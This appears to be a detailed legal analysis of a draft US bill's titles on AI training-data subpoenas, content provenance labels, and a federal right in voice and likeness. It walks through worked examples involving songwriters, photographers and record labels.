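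The safeguards against mass requests are weaker. The draft doesn't limit the number of subpoenas, and clerks couldn't turn down a properly completed one. Chen doubts that the penalties for bad faith would prevent strategic misuse. Those penalties would be hard to apply, because an owner who sincerely believes that every AI company has used her songs could subpoena them all in good faith. A small developer's main protection would be asking a judge to find the burden excessive, which costs money.

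However, owners would gain bargaining power. Chen expects that proof of use would help them negotiate licenses, including blanket licenses that cover many owners' works. AGG thinks disclosure could also benefit developers who license their training data, because business customers increasingly want models whose training data they can audit.

These benefits depend on developers having records to disclose. Chen writes that the bill would require them to keep traceable records of their training data, but its text contains no such requirement. Under the ordinary rules, a subpoena covers only documents that the recipient has or controls. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but a developer that routinely deleted its datasets before anyone complained might argue that it had complied even though it disclosed nothing. Developers would have a stronger reason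 to keep records if the presumption of copying also applied when the records were missing.

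## Origin labels and the consent they require

A subpoena under Title XIII can show a songwriter what a developer has already used. Title XIV, the COPIED Act, would protect works in advance if they carry a digital label recording where they came from. Nobody could train AI commercially on labeled works without the owner's consent, even if the training was fair use. The draft calls the label "content provenance information" and defines it as "state-of-the-art, machine-readable information documenting the origin and history" of digital content.

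### How a label works and how it gets lost

The leading standard for origin labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record, called a manifest, of what made the file and how it was edited. The program computes a hash, a number that changes if the protected parts of the file change, stores it in the manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the manifest is true or that the signer owns the work.

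Manifests are easy to lose because they sit alongside the picture or sound in the file. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and websites that compress or resize uploads usually discard it. In a test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its manifest when the tester used the download button but lost it when the tester right-clicked and chose "Save as".

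A watermark is a pattern of slight changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can read. It can contain a number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. A service can also look up the manifest by digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the picture or sound. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), rates watermarks as more likely than manifests to survive uploading, though sophisticated users can still remove them.

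On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Fifteen of their 17 files carried detectable signals of AI origin. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of those signals were gone, except the ones that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors could read. In a Washington Post test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms stripped the marker from an AI-generated video.

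Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested whether software could still identify altered copies. A watermark or a fingerprint worked for 69 percent of the image copies, so nearly a third had no usable link to a manifest. The built-in detector of one watermarking system, TrustMark, also found a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of images that had none, depending on the version. A service that checks for a particular number can avoid most such errors, but a developer scanning millions of unfamiliar pictures doesn't know which number to check for.

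Labels can also expire. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from an Arizona state government pilot that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

Lyrics are harder to label than recordings. According to Young and colleagues, C2PA manifests work for text only when it is in a format such as PDF or an Office document, and paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks. If fans type a songwriter's lyrics into a website, the copy will normally have no label.

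### Duties of standard setters, toolmakers and platforms

Title XIV would have the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) form a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for labels, watermarks and the detection of AI-generated content. NIST would also fund prize contests, research how well the technology resists tampering, and run a public education campaign. The draft sets no deadline for the standards.

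Starting two years after enactment, companies that sell tools mainly for creating or modifying content would have to let users attach origin labels. The companies would have to consider NIST's standards but wouldn't have to follow them. If a user attached a label, the company would have to use reasonable security measures, as far as technically feasible, to make the label hard to remove. Users could still release AI-generated songs without a label.

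Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, objected that the same wording in the 2024 bill covers office software, phone cameras and Photoshop, and it does seem to. Adding a labeling option would cost Adobe little, since its programs already attach C2PA labels, but it could be expensive for a small company that sells a recording app.

The draft would bar large platforms from removing or disabling labels, or separating them from the content so that users can't see them. The only exception would be for research into the platform's own security. Large platforms are websites and apps with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or at least 25 million monthly users in three of the previous 12 months. Anyone else would break the law only by knowingly tampering with a label to further an unfair or deceptive practice.

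The platform rule doesn't require bad intent, so a site that discards manifests when it compresses photos would violate it. A California law will require large platforms to retain labels from January 2027, but only as far as technically feasible, according to Young and colleagues. The draft has no such limit. It also has no privacy exception, so a platform could be liable for deleting a user's location from a label. Platforms would have to comply about 18 months sooner than toolmakers.

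The draft wouldn't require platforms to tell users which posts are AI-generated, which they now do unevenly. Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67 percent of the AI content, while Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images.

### A second barrier to training

Section 1405(c) contains the consent rule, which the March summary from Senator Blackburn's office leaves out. It would prohibit anyone from knowingly using labeled works for a commercial purpose to train AI or generate synthetic content without the owner's "express, informed consent". The user would also have to follow the copyright owner's terms, including any on payment. The rule would cover works whose labels someone had illegally removed, if the user knew or should have known of the removal.

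Fair use would not be a defense to a violation of section 1405(c), because the violation would be separate from copyright infringement and fall under a different law. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Senators propose COPIED Act* (2024) noted that the original bill had no exception for fair use. The draft doesn't add one. Title XIV would leave copyright owners' other rights intact, but the draft has no similar protection for people who use their works.

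If Congress dropped Title XV and the Supreme Court then held that AI training is fair use, a company could train on an unlabeled country song without paying but would still need consent to train on a labeled one. That consent must be express, so an implied license from a website that admits automated programs wouldn't be enough. Permission buried in a platform's terms of service might count as express, but a court could doubt that it was informed.

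The consent rule is in some respects narrower than the exclusion of training from fair use. A university could still train a genre classifier for noncommercial research. A developer could also avoid the rule by buying old CDs and copying the songs, since the discs have no origin labels. Where labels are intact, software could skip the labeled files or use any contact details in them to request a license. That would be easier than finding the owner of every unlabeled work on the internet.

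The rule is broader in other respects. It covers any digital representation of a work of authorship "described in section 102" of the Copyright Act, and it doesn't clearly require the copyright to be in force. Public Knowledge warned that the rule could cover public domain works. A publisher that scanned and labeled a 1910 hymnal might argue that developers need its consent to train on the scan, even though anyone may copy the hymns.

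### Who could enforce the rules

The FTC could treat violations like breaches of its own rules on unfair and deceptive practices, for which it can seek civil penalties. State attorneys general and other authorized state officials could sue in federal court on behalf of residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and they couldn't sue a defendant over a violation that the FTC was already pursuing. The text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office also keeps a sentence from the older bill that would have the FTC enforce "this Act". Those words literally cover all seventeen titles of the draft, which looks like an editing mistake.

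Owners of labeled works could sue over the removal of a label or the use of a work without consent. They could ask for a court order, compensation for their losses, and reasonable litigation costs, including lawyers' fees. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the violation, and wouldn't have to register the work first. They could apparently sue in state court. Barton Herbison of the Nashville Songwriters Association International praised the 2025 bill partly because songwriters can better afford a local court, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*.

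Title XIV provides no statutory damages, so if an owner normally charges $200 to license a photograph, a court might award only $200 plus legal costs. The owner could write a price of $1 million into the terms of use, but a judge would probably ask what the owner had lost.

### A photograph that lost its label

Suppose a photographer attaches a signed label to her picture of a singer and posts it on a large social network, which discards the label when it compresses the file. A company then scrapes the compressed copy and trains a commercial image generator on it.

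The network would have broken the platform rule, so the photographer could sue it, but her losses from the missing label might be small or hard to prove. To win against the developer, she would have to show that it knew or should have known that someone had illegally removed a label. She could point to published tests showing that platforms routinely strip labels. The developer could answer that most photos never had a label, and that nothing about this copy suggested that it had. If the photo also had a watermark that the developer could easily have read, her case would be much stronger.

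The result could change if the label disappeared in some other way, for example because a fan posted a screenshot of the photo on a small blog. In that case, probably nobody would have removed the label illegally, and the photographer would have to argue that it was still "associated with" the copy, such as through a watermark that leads to the stored manifest.

The draft is also unclear about who may sue. Section 1406 lets a person sue if they own content that "has" a label attached to or associated with it. The developer could argue that the copy it used no longer had one. The photographer could reply that her original still has one, and that Congress can't have meant removing a label to end her right to sue, because the same section lets owners sue over removal. Her reading is better, but Congress could settle the matter by changing "has" to "has or had".

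### What current law already forbids

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which dates from 1998, protects "copyright management information", such as a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and its terms of use. An origin label that contains these details already has some protection, but a note that a picture came from an AI generator usually wouldn't. The bill's sponsors were therefore only partly right when they stated in 2025 that no law prohibits removing content provenance information.

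Section 1202 requires a link to copyright infringement, which Title XIV would remove. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), real estate photographers sued a company whose software stripped information from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't shown that the company knew or had reason to know that the removal would help someone infringe. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' section 1202 claim because Meta's training was fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal.

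| | Section 1202 | Title XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Details such as author, owner and terms of use | Machine-readable record of origin and history |
| When removal is illegal | Intentional removal with reason to know it will aid or hide infringement | Any removal by a large platform; for others, knowing removal that furthers an unfair or deceptive practice |
| Training on the work | Not prohibited in itself | Requires consent if commercial and knowing |
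| Money for owners | Actual losses and the violator's profits, or $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | Compensation for losses |
| Time to sue | Three years after the claim arises | Four years after the owner discovers the violation or should have |

The Ryman photographer would therefore have an easier case against the network under Title XIV, but she could recover more if she won under section 1202.

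### The COPIED Act in Congress

Senator Cantwell introduced the first COPIED Act on 11 July 2024 with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Public Knowledge reported that the Commerce Committee might take it up within weeks, but LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists no action after the bill went to the committee. The same three senators reintroduced it as S. 1396 on 9 April 2025. GovInfo showed no further action as of February 2026.

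Blackburn copied nearly all the operative text of the U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) into Title XIV, but left out its opening statement that AI-generated content "competes unfairly" with the works used to train AI.

Public Knowledge calls the consent rule an "end run around copyright law". Supporters could answer that the rule applies only to owners who choose to label their works. That answer will weaken if cameras and editing programs start attaching labels automatically, because the rule would then cover many new works whose owners never chose to label them.

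Public Knowledge also warns that a reviewer who quotes a book could break the law by using an AI grammar checker. That seems unlikely, since the rule covers only content that algorithms generate or "significantly" modify. Public Knowledge's other example, translating the review with AI, is more convincing. American Action Forum's *COPIED Act of 2024* raises concerns about parody and satire. A comedian who sold an AI-made parody of a labeled song would need the owner's permission, even if copyright law treated the parody as fair use.

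The Foundation for American Innovation's *The COPIED Act's Copyright Poison Pill* objects that the bill has no research exception and favors the largest AI companies, which can afford licenses and lawsuits. The research objection is overstated because noncommercial research falls outside the consent rule. The objection about large companies is stronger, since a startup would have to check for missing labels with detectors that make mistakes. The foundation supports NIST's work on standards and wants Congress to drop only the liability for training. That change would leave songwriters with a better way to identify their recordings, but no new right to be paid when a developer trains on them.

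## A federal right in voice and likeness

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would give every person the right to authorize the use of their voice or visual likeness in a "digital replica". This would cover a new song that only imitates a singer's voice, whereas an origin label can help identify her own recordings. The right would be separate from copyright, so a company that wanted to release an AI-made cover of a country hit in the original singer's voice would need both a license for the composition and the singer's permission.

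### What counts as a digital replica

The text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" imitation of a person's voice or appearance. The imitation must be "readily identifiable" as that person and appear in a sound recording, image, video or transmission. Either the person didn't perform or appear in that work, or someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of what they did. A generated song in a singer's voice meets the first test. Real concert footage would probably meet the second if someone changed her lyrics into praise for a political candidate.

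The backup singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford wouldn't have made a digital replica, because no computer generated her voice. A cartoon of a singer isn't a replica either, because it isn't highly realistic, and neither is a song in the singer's style if the voice is plainly someone else's. State law can cover more. In one California case, a court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over a robot in a blonde wig and long gown that turned letters on a game-show set. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a July 2024 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, advised Congress to cover only replicas that convincingly appear to be the real person.

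The definition also excludes sampling, remixing, mastering and remastering "authorized by the copyright holder". Without this exception, a new track containing two seconds of an old vocal might count as a recording in which the singer "did not actually perform". The copyright holder for a sound recording is commonly the label, so a label could approve a remix over the singer's objection.

It is less clear whether the label could use AI to turn her English vocal into Spanish. The label could call the result a remix, and she could call it a material alteration of her performance. In *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024) wrote that the same wording probably limited the reuse of performances, but she was unsure how much.

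Everyone would have the right, famous or not. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, some states protect only people whose identity has commercial value, and an Arizona statute covers only soldiers. The office recommended protecting everyone because anybody can be the victim of a fake explicit image or a phone call in a relative's cloned voice. However, the draft doesn't specify who must be able to identify the voice. A new singer's voice may be familiar only to her family and a few hundred fans, so she would have a stronger case if the person who posted a song imitating her voice had also used her name.

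### A right that can be licensed but not sold

The right would be a form of property, but nobody could assign it while the person was alive. An assignment transfers the right completely, so the buyer then controls it. A license gives permission to use the right, and it can be exclusive and limited to certain uses or a certain period.

Universal Music told the Copyright Office that the right should be assignable like other intellectual property, so that artists could delegate enforcement. The office disagreed because it regarded the right as a hybrid of property and privacy, and people can generally waive or license privacy rights but can't sell them.

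A license from a living adult would have to meet three conditions:

- it lasts no more than 10 years;
- it is in writing, signed by the person or an "authorized representative";
- it includes a "reasonably specific description" of how the licensee intends to use the replica.

A license from someone under 18 would need a court's approval and would have to end within five years and no later than their 18th birthday. A license signed at age 11 would end by age 16, and one signed at 16 would end by 18.

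None of these rules would apply to a license governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas.

### A new singer signs with a label

A singer signing her first recording contract has little bargaining power. The label might ask for permission to imitate her voice "in any medium, forever", and she might agree to get the deal. The Copyright Office reports that some entertainment contracts already transfer permanent control over a performer's identity.

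Under Title XII, a license is valid "only to the extent" that it lasts no more than 10 years, so a court would probably shorten a longer license to 10 years rather than cancel it. The words "any medium" are a bigger problem for the label, because they may be too vague to be a reasonably specific description. If so, the replica license would be invalid, but she would still owe the label the albums she had promised. If the license was valid, she could negotiate again at 32, when she might be famous enough to refuse or demand much more money.

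The 10-year limit has a large exception. A label could keep using a replica that was already "embodied" in a recording, as long as it followed the terms of the expired license. The Copyright Office had recommended something similar, so that a label could keep selling recordings it had prepared during the license. But the draft doesn't require the label to have released them. A label could generate several hundred songs in the ninth year and release them over the following decades, if the license allowed it. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to recordings released before the license expired.

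In *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, Rothman (2025) objects to this exception in the 2025 bill, which has the same license rules as Title XII. She also objects that a manager could sign as the "authorized representative" without the singer seeing the license, and she asks whether a phrase such as "in audio-visual works" would count as reasonably specific. If it did, the singer could appear in videos, including pornographic ones, without knowing she had authorized them.

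Lawyers for buyers are already working around the time limit. Fox Rothschild's *No Fakes Act Draft Catalog Acquisition to Include Digital Replica Right* (2025) advises them to replace "perpetual" grants with ones that last for the life of the right, including any renewals or extensions. The draft doesn't mention automatic renewal of licenses. A court would probably refuse to treat one signature as consent to a series of 10-year licenses, since the limit would then have little effect.

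The exemption for union agreements could matter more than any of these details. In April 2024, members of SAG-AFTRA, which represents recording artists as well as actors, approved an agreement with several major labels that covers voice replicas. If that agreement governed the singer's license, neither the 10-year limit nor the requirement to describe the uses would apply. She would depend on the union's terms, which include rules on consent and payment. Rothman argues that each performer should keep control even when a union bargains well.

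An exclusive license could also restrict the singer herself. She might need the label's permission to release a Spanish version of her own song made with AI, and the draft doesn't specify whether the label could sue her if she released it without permission. Title XII would leave existing state publicity rights in place. If a state allowed her to sell her state right, the label might own it permanently while she regained the federal right after 10 years. Neither could then safely release a new replica without the other's permission.

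Singers with older contracts would gain less. Title XII imposes no liability for conduct covered by a license or contract signed before enactment, so a label that got broad rights in a 2015 contract could keep relying on them.

Rothman concludes that the bill protects record labels and technology companies better than the people whose voices it covers. Its supporters can reply that it would still improve on the present situation. Complete Music Update (2024) reported that managers had worried labels would press artists to hand over the new right forever. The ban on assignment and the 10-year limit both address that worry. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act* lists SAG-AFTRA among the bill's supporters, alongside Universal, Warner and the RIAA.

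The union's support suggests that performers expect to benefit overall. It is weaker evidence about singers without a union agreement, who would have only the license rules to protect them. Those singers would get a second chance to negotiate, which current law doesn't guarantee. Requiring the singer's own signature would address the objection about managers without burdening the labels much.

### The term after death

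The right would continue after death, even if the person had never used it commercially. Heirs could inherit it, sell it, or license it for longer than 10 years. It isn't clear whether a living singer could agree to a sale that takes effect when she dies. The law firm Reed Smith thinks the wording seems to allow this but needs clarification. If such sales are allowed, a label could ask a new artist to sell the right that continues after her death in the same contract that licenses it during her life.

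The first term would last 10 years. The owner could then renew the right for five years at a time by showing "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the last two years of the current term. The owner would also have to file a notice, under penalty of perjury, with the Copyright Office during those two years. The right would end no later than 70 years after death.

For a singer who died on 1 June 2030, after the law took effect, the dates would be:

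| Period | What her heirs would have to do |
|---|---|
| June 2030 to June 2040 | Nothing |
| June 2040 to June 2045 | Use her voice or likeness publicly, and file a notice, between June 2038 and June 2040 |
| June 2045 to June 2100 | Do the same in the last two years of each five-year term, for 11 more renewals |
| After 1 June 2100 | No renewal possible |

If the heirs missed a filing, the federal right would end, and the draft provides no way to revive it. Other people could then release new songs in her voice without violating Title XII, although state law might still prevent them.

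The Copyright Office concluded that protection after death wasn't necessary to achieve the law's main aims, which it described as protecting working artists' livelihoods and living people's dignity, and keeping the public safe from fraud. If Congress wanted such protection anyway, the office recommended an initial term of less than 20 years, possibly with extensions for continued commercial use. Title XII follows that recommendation.

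Tying renewal to use creates a problem for families who want no use. Gilden and Subotnik, in *Digital Replica Rights and Postmortem Policy Levers*, give the example of the comedian Robin Williams, who didn't want anyone to commercialize his voice or likeness after his death. They object that the bill provides no clear way to opt out. Rothman adds that the right would count toward estate tax, so heirs might have to sell replicas to pay the tax.

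The renewal rule requires public use of the voice or likeness, but that use doesn't have to involve a digital replica. A singer's family might therefore qualify by continuing to sell her old records. The family of someone who never had a public career would find it harder to qualify.

Rothman warned in *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers’ Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* (2023) that a right in dead stars' voices and likenesses would encourage companies to use replicas of them in place of new talent. The talent agency WME told the Copyright Office that estates need the right to protect artists' legacies from unauthorized fakes. Both could be correct, since an estate that can block unauthorized replicas can also charge for authorized ones.

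### Does Elvis Presley have a right left to renew?

The right in Title XII would apply to people whether they died before or after enactment, and it would pass to their heirs or other successors. But the 10-year term begins at death, so the right of Elvis Presley, who died on 16 August 1977, would have expired on 16 August 1987.

To renew the right, Presley's successors would have had to file a notice with the Copyright Office between August 1985 and August 1987, decades before the draft was written. The draft provides that the right ends when the first term "terminates without renewal". Read literally, this means Presley's federal right has already expired.

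His successors could argue that Congress expressly included the dead and can't have meant to give them a right that had already expired. Because the successors have used his voice and image publicly for decades, a court could treat the earlier terms as renewed. If the five-year terms are counted from 1987, the current one would end on 16 August 2027. If the law took effect before then, the successors could file their first notice and keep renewing until 16 August 2047, 70 years after his death.

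The literal reading is stronger, because even if the clause doesn't help Presley, it would still cover people who died less than 10 years before the law took effect. Loretta Lynn, for example, died in October 2022, so her heirs would have the right until October 2032 and could renew it in the ordinary way. The draft also requires a renewal filing within a particular two-year period, and a court would have to ignore that requirement to help Presley's successors. The head of the Copyright Office could resolve ambiguities in the registration rules, but that power doesn't clearly extend to reviving an expired right.

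Presley's successors would therefore probably have no federal right. Hank Williams's successors would have none on either reading, because he died on 1 January 1953 and the 70-year limit passed in 2023.

The problem seems to come from an incomplete revision. The 2023 discussion draft gave everyone, including people who had already died, a right lasting a flat 70 years after death, as ScheerPost's *Congress Should Just Say No to NO FAKES* (2024) pointed out. Under that version, Presley's right would have lasted until 2047. In 2024 the sponsors replaced the flat term with a renewable one but didn't add a starting date for people who were already dead. If Congress wants to include them, it could start their first term on the date of enactment. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress in June 2026 has the same 10-year term and five-year renewals.

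Presley's successors would still have Tennessee law, which protects a dead person's identity for as long as someone keeps using it commercially. The gap matters more to investors who expect a national right. Fox Rothschild advises buyers of dead artists' catalogs to acquire rights under future laws, because the bill would give the new right to the buyers. The firm mentions Primary Wave's purchase of a stake in rights belonging to the estate of the Notorious B.I.G. The rapper died in March 1997, so on the literal reading his first term ended in 2007 and the investors would get no federal right.

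### From the first NO FAKES draft to Title XII

Senator Marsha Blackburn helped sponsor the NO FAKES Act from its first discussion draft, which she released on 12 October 2023 with Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republican Thom Tillis. Her announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Tillis, Klobuchar Announce Draft Of Bill To Protect Voice* (2023), cited "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated imitations of Drake and The Weeknd that was played hundreds of thousands of times within days.

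The 2023 draft did not limit the length of a license. Rothman proposed a maximum of seven years and argued that the draft mainly served record labels worried about competition from AI-generated songs. She also thought Drake and The Weeknd already had excellent claims under state law. The Copyright Office's later survey partly supports that point, since famous performers often have a claim, but some states recognize no right at all.

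Senate staff then negotiated many drafts with the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association, according to Hughes in *NO FAKES Act*. The four senators introduced the resulting bill on 31 July 2024. It added the ban on assignment, the 10-year license limit, the protections for minors and the renewable term after death. It also removed a reference to the performer having a lawyer from the 2023 draft's conditions for a license. Rothman called the bill a major improvement but still wanted narrower licenses.

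The Copyright Office released its report the same day and said a federal law was "urgently needed". The office's proposal and the bill would both have protected everyone, banned assignment of the right and limited licenses. The bill would also have made it illegal to produce a replica without consent, even if nobody published it, but the office thought private experiments were usually harmless and could help artists develop new work.

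Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis introduced the next version on 9 April 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2025* (2025) covers only replicas made available to the public, as the office had recommended. Most of its new text concerns online platforms and tools for making replicas. It leaves the license rules and the term of protection after death unchanged.

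Blackburn copied that bill into Title XII almost unchanged. Her main revision was to the cutoff date for preserving state laws on digital replicas. The 2025 bill would have preserved laws that existed on 2 January 2025, which Rothman thought unfairly favored states such as Tennessee and California that had acted early. Title XII moves the date to the day before enactment, so states that acted later could keep their laws too.

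| | 2023 draft | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | Title XII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a replica without publishing it | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Longest license from a living adult | No limit | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Term after death | 70 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Same as 2024 | Same as 2024 |
| State laws on replicas that would survive | All | Mainly those existing on 2 January 2025 | Same as 2024 | Mainly those existing the day before enactment |

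In May 2026, Blackburn and the same three senators also introduced a revised NO FAKES Act as a bill separate from her larger draft. This version may have the best chance yet of becoming law, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

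## Liability, takedowns and exceptions for digital replicas

People would themselves enforce the right in voice and likeness by suing violators and asking websites to take replicas down. Title XII doesn't assign enforcement to a federal agency or create a crime.

### Publishing a replica or offering a tool to make one

The text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would prohibit two acts. One is making a digital replica available to the public without the right holder's permission, for example by posting, streaming or selling it. The other is offering the public a tool for making unauthorized replicas of particular people. A tool would be illegal if any of these conditions applied:

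- its primary purpose is to produce unauthorized replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people;
- it has little commercial use apart from that;
- its provider, or someone working with the provider, promotes it for that purpose.

Congress used the same structure in 1998 to ban tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. An app built to imitate one country star would need her permission. A general program that clones whatever voice the user supplies would probably be legal, even if some users cloned famous singers. Title XII would also protect its maker from liability for replicas that users publish. The maker would lose that protection if it advertised the program as a way to copy a named star's voice without her consent.

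An individual or an ordinary company would be liable only if they knew that the material was an unauthorized replica or an illegal tool, or deliberately avoided finding out. A listener who shares a cloned song believing it is real wouldn't be liable. But a person could be liable without knowing that the use is illegal. A comedian who wrongly thinks a sketch counts as parody could still be liable, because they would know that the voice was an unauthorized copy.

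An online service would be liable only after it received a formal notice or a court order about the material, or deliberately avoided receiving one. The term "online service" covers websites and apps that mainly offer users' uploads, and music services that offer any uploads from users. App stores, search engines and cloud storage companies that give the public access to uploads can opt in by registering an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices. Companies that only provide internet access wouldn't be liable.

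### Who could sue

The person imitated could sue, as could anyone who had acquired the power to authorize replicas of that person, such as an heir. A parent or guardian could sue on behalf of a child. Plaintiffs would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it.

A record company could also sue over a replica of a singer if it had an exclusive recording contract with her, or an exclusive license to distribute or transmit at least one work containing her performance. It could sue without holding a license to replicate her voice. This would help a new singer who can't afford a lawyer, but it could also bring the company into conflict with her. If she liked a fan's cloned song and ignored it, the company could still sue the fan, because ignoring a song doesn't authorize it. The draft doesn't specify whether she and the company could each collect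 damages for the same song.

### One cloned song from upload to lawsuit

Suppose a fan clones a country singer's voice with a general-purpose program, has it sing a love song he wrote, and uploads the result to a large video site on 1 March. He puts her name in the title, followed by "AI-generated". She hasn't given permission.

The fan violates Title XII as soon as he posts the song, because he knows that the voice is a copy and that he has no permission. Labeling the song "AI-generated" doesn't help him, because Title XII expressly rules out the defense that someone disclosed the use of AI or admitted that a replica was unauthorized.

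The video site isn't liable yet. On 10 March, the singer's record company sends a signed notice to the site's registered agent. The notice must identify the singer, show where the song is, give the company's contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized. The safe harbor protects a service from liability for what users upload. To stay within it, the site must remove the song "as soon as is technically and practically feasible" and take reasonable steps to tell the company and the fan promptly about the removal.

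The site then has to watch for further copies. It computes a digital fingerprint of the song and compares new uploads with it. If another user posts the same recording on 12 March, the site must remove it without waiting for another notice. This duty covers only copies uploaded after the site has processed the first notice, so the record company would have to find and report a copy posted on 5 March.

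The site can choose how to compute the fingerprint, as long as a false match is practically impossible. A cryptographic hash, like the one in an origin label, would meet that standard with little computation, but it would miss a copy with one second cut from the end. Software that recognizes the sound could catch the shortened copy, but with a greater risk of mistakes. App stores and search engines wouldn't have to match fingerprints, but app stores would need a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts in appropriate cases.

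The fan learns of the removal on 11 March and believes that his song is a parody. Title XII doesn't let him dispute the removal by writing to the site. He would have to sue the record company in a US court by 25 March, claiming that its notice was false or deceptive. The site could then restore the song without owing him or the company money for doing so, but it wouldn't have to. If he sued after 25 March, he could still seek damages for a false notice, but the site wouldn't have this protection if it restored the song.

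If the record company does not know who the fan is, it could get a subpoena from a court clerk without a judge's review, as under Title XIII. It would have to file a copy of its notice and swear that it wants to identify him to protect rights under Title XII. The site would then have to disclose what it knows about his identity.

### What a violation would cost

Title XII sets fixed sums that a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss:

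| Violator | Publishing a replica | Offering a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per instance, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |
| Any other company or organization | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |

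The fan would owe $5,000 for each song he posted, however many people heard it. The video site would owe nothing if it followed the safe harbor rules. If it ignored the notice and had made no good-faith effort to comply with those rules, it would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission of the song, up to $750,000. A popular song could reach that cap, which takes 150 instances, within minutes. The cap is five times the maximum statutory damages for willfully infringing the copyright in one work.

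A plaintiff could instead recover actual losses plus the violator's profits if that total were higher. Courts could also award punitive damages for willful violations and order the violator to stop.

A losing defendant would have to pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover fees only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. For the fan, the plaintiff's fees could easily exceed the $5,000. Someone with a good parody defense might therefore settle, since even winning could leave them with a lawyer's bill.

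Anyone who knowingly made an important false statement in a takedown notice would owe the uploader or the online service $25,000 per notice, or the actual losses and legal costs if these were higher. Failing to review in good faith whether the material was a digital replica would count as a knowing false statement.

### News, documentary, satire and parody

Some uses of a replica would be legal without permission:

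- genuine news, public affairs or sports coverage, if the replica is the subject of the coverage or materially relevant to it;
- portrayals of a person as themselves in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner, including some fictionalization;
- uses consistent with the public interest in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- advertisements for works that use a replica in these ways, if the replica is relevant to the work advertised.

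None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

A television report could play part of the fan's song while explaining how he made it. A comedian could clone the singer's voice to make fun of her or, because the exceptions include satire, a politician. Copyright law protects satire less. In the 2 Live Crew case, the Supreme Court gave more room to parody, which comments on the work it borrows from, than to satire aimed at something else. The fan's love song doesn't comment on anything, so it would probably fall outside the exceptions.

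A documentary couldn't use a replica of someone to give the false impression that the person took part. A clear caption is not a defense in itself, but it could help the filmmaker as evidence of what viewers would believe. The rule for music is stricter. A film about a singer's life could re-create a conversation in her voice, but the producers would need permission to add an AI-generated song in her voice to the soundtrack, unless the First Amendment protected that use. The draft leaves courts to decide when that protection applies.

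The list of exceptions has gaps. A fictional drama featuring a real senator is not clearly historical or biographical, and a classroom exercise may not count as scholarship. Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries prefers copyright's more flexible fair use test, according to Reason magazine. A fixed list gives clearer answers for the uses it names, but it would leave courts less room to protect uses Congress hadn't foreseen.

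### The free-speech case against the title

Critics worry most about takedown notices against lawful replicas. For example, a singer's record company might send a site a notice about a comedian's parody song that uses a replica of the singer's voice. Removing the song would cost the site almost nothing. If the site leaves it up and a court later rejects the parody defense, the site would owe at least $25,000 plus legal fees.

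Title XII would limit a site's liability for a song to actual losses if the site had registered an agent and reasonably believed that the song did not "qualify as a digital replica". The limit would not cover a reasonable mistake about whether an exception applies, such as one for a convincing parody in a cloned voice, because the parody is still a digital replica.

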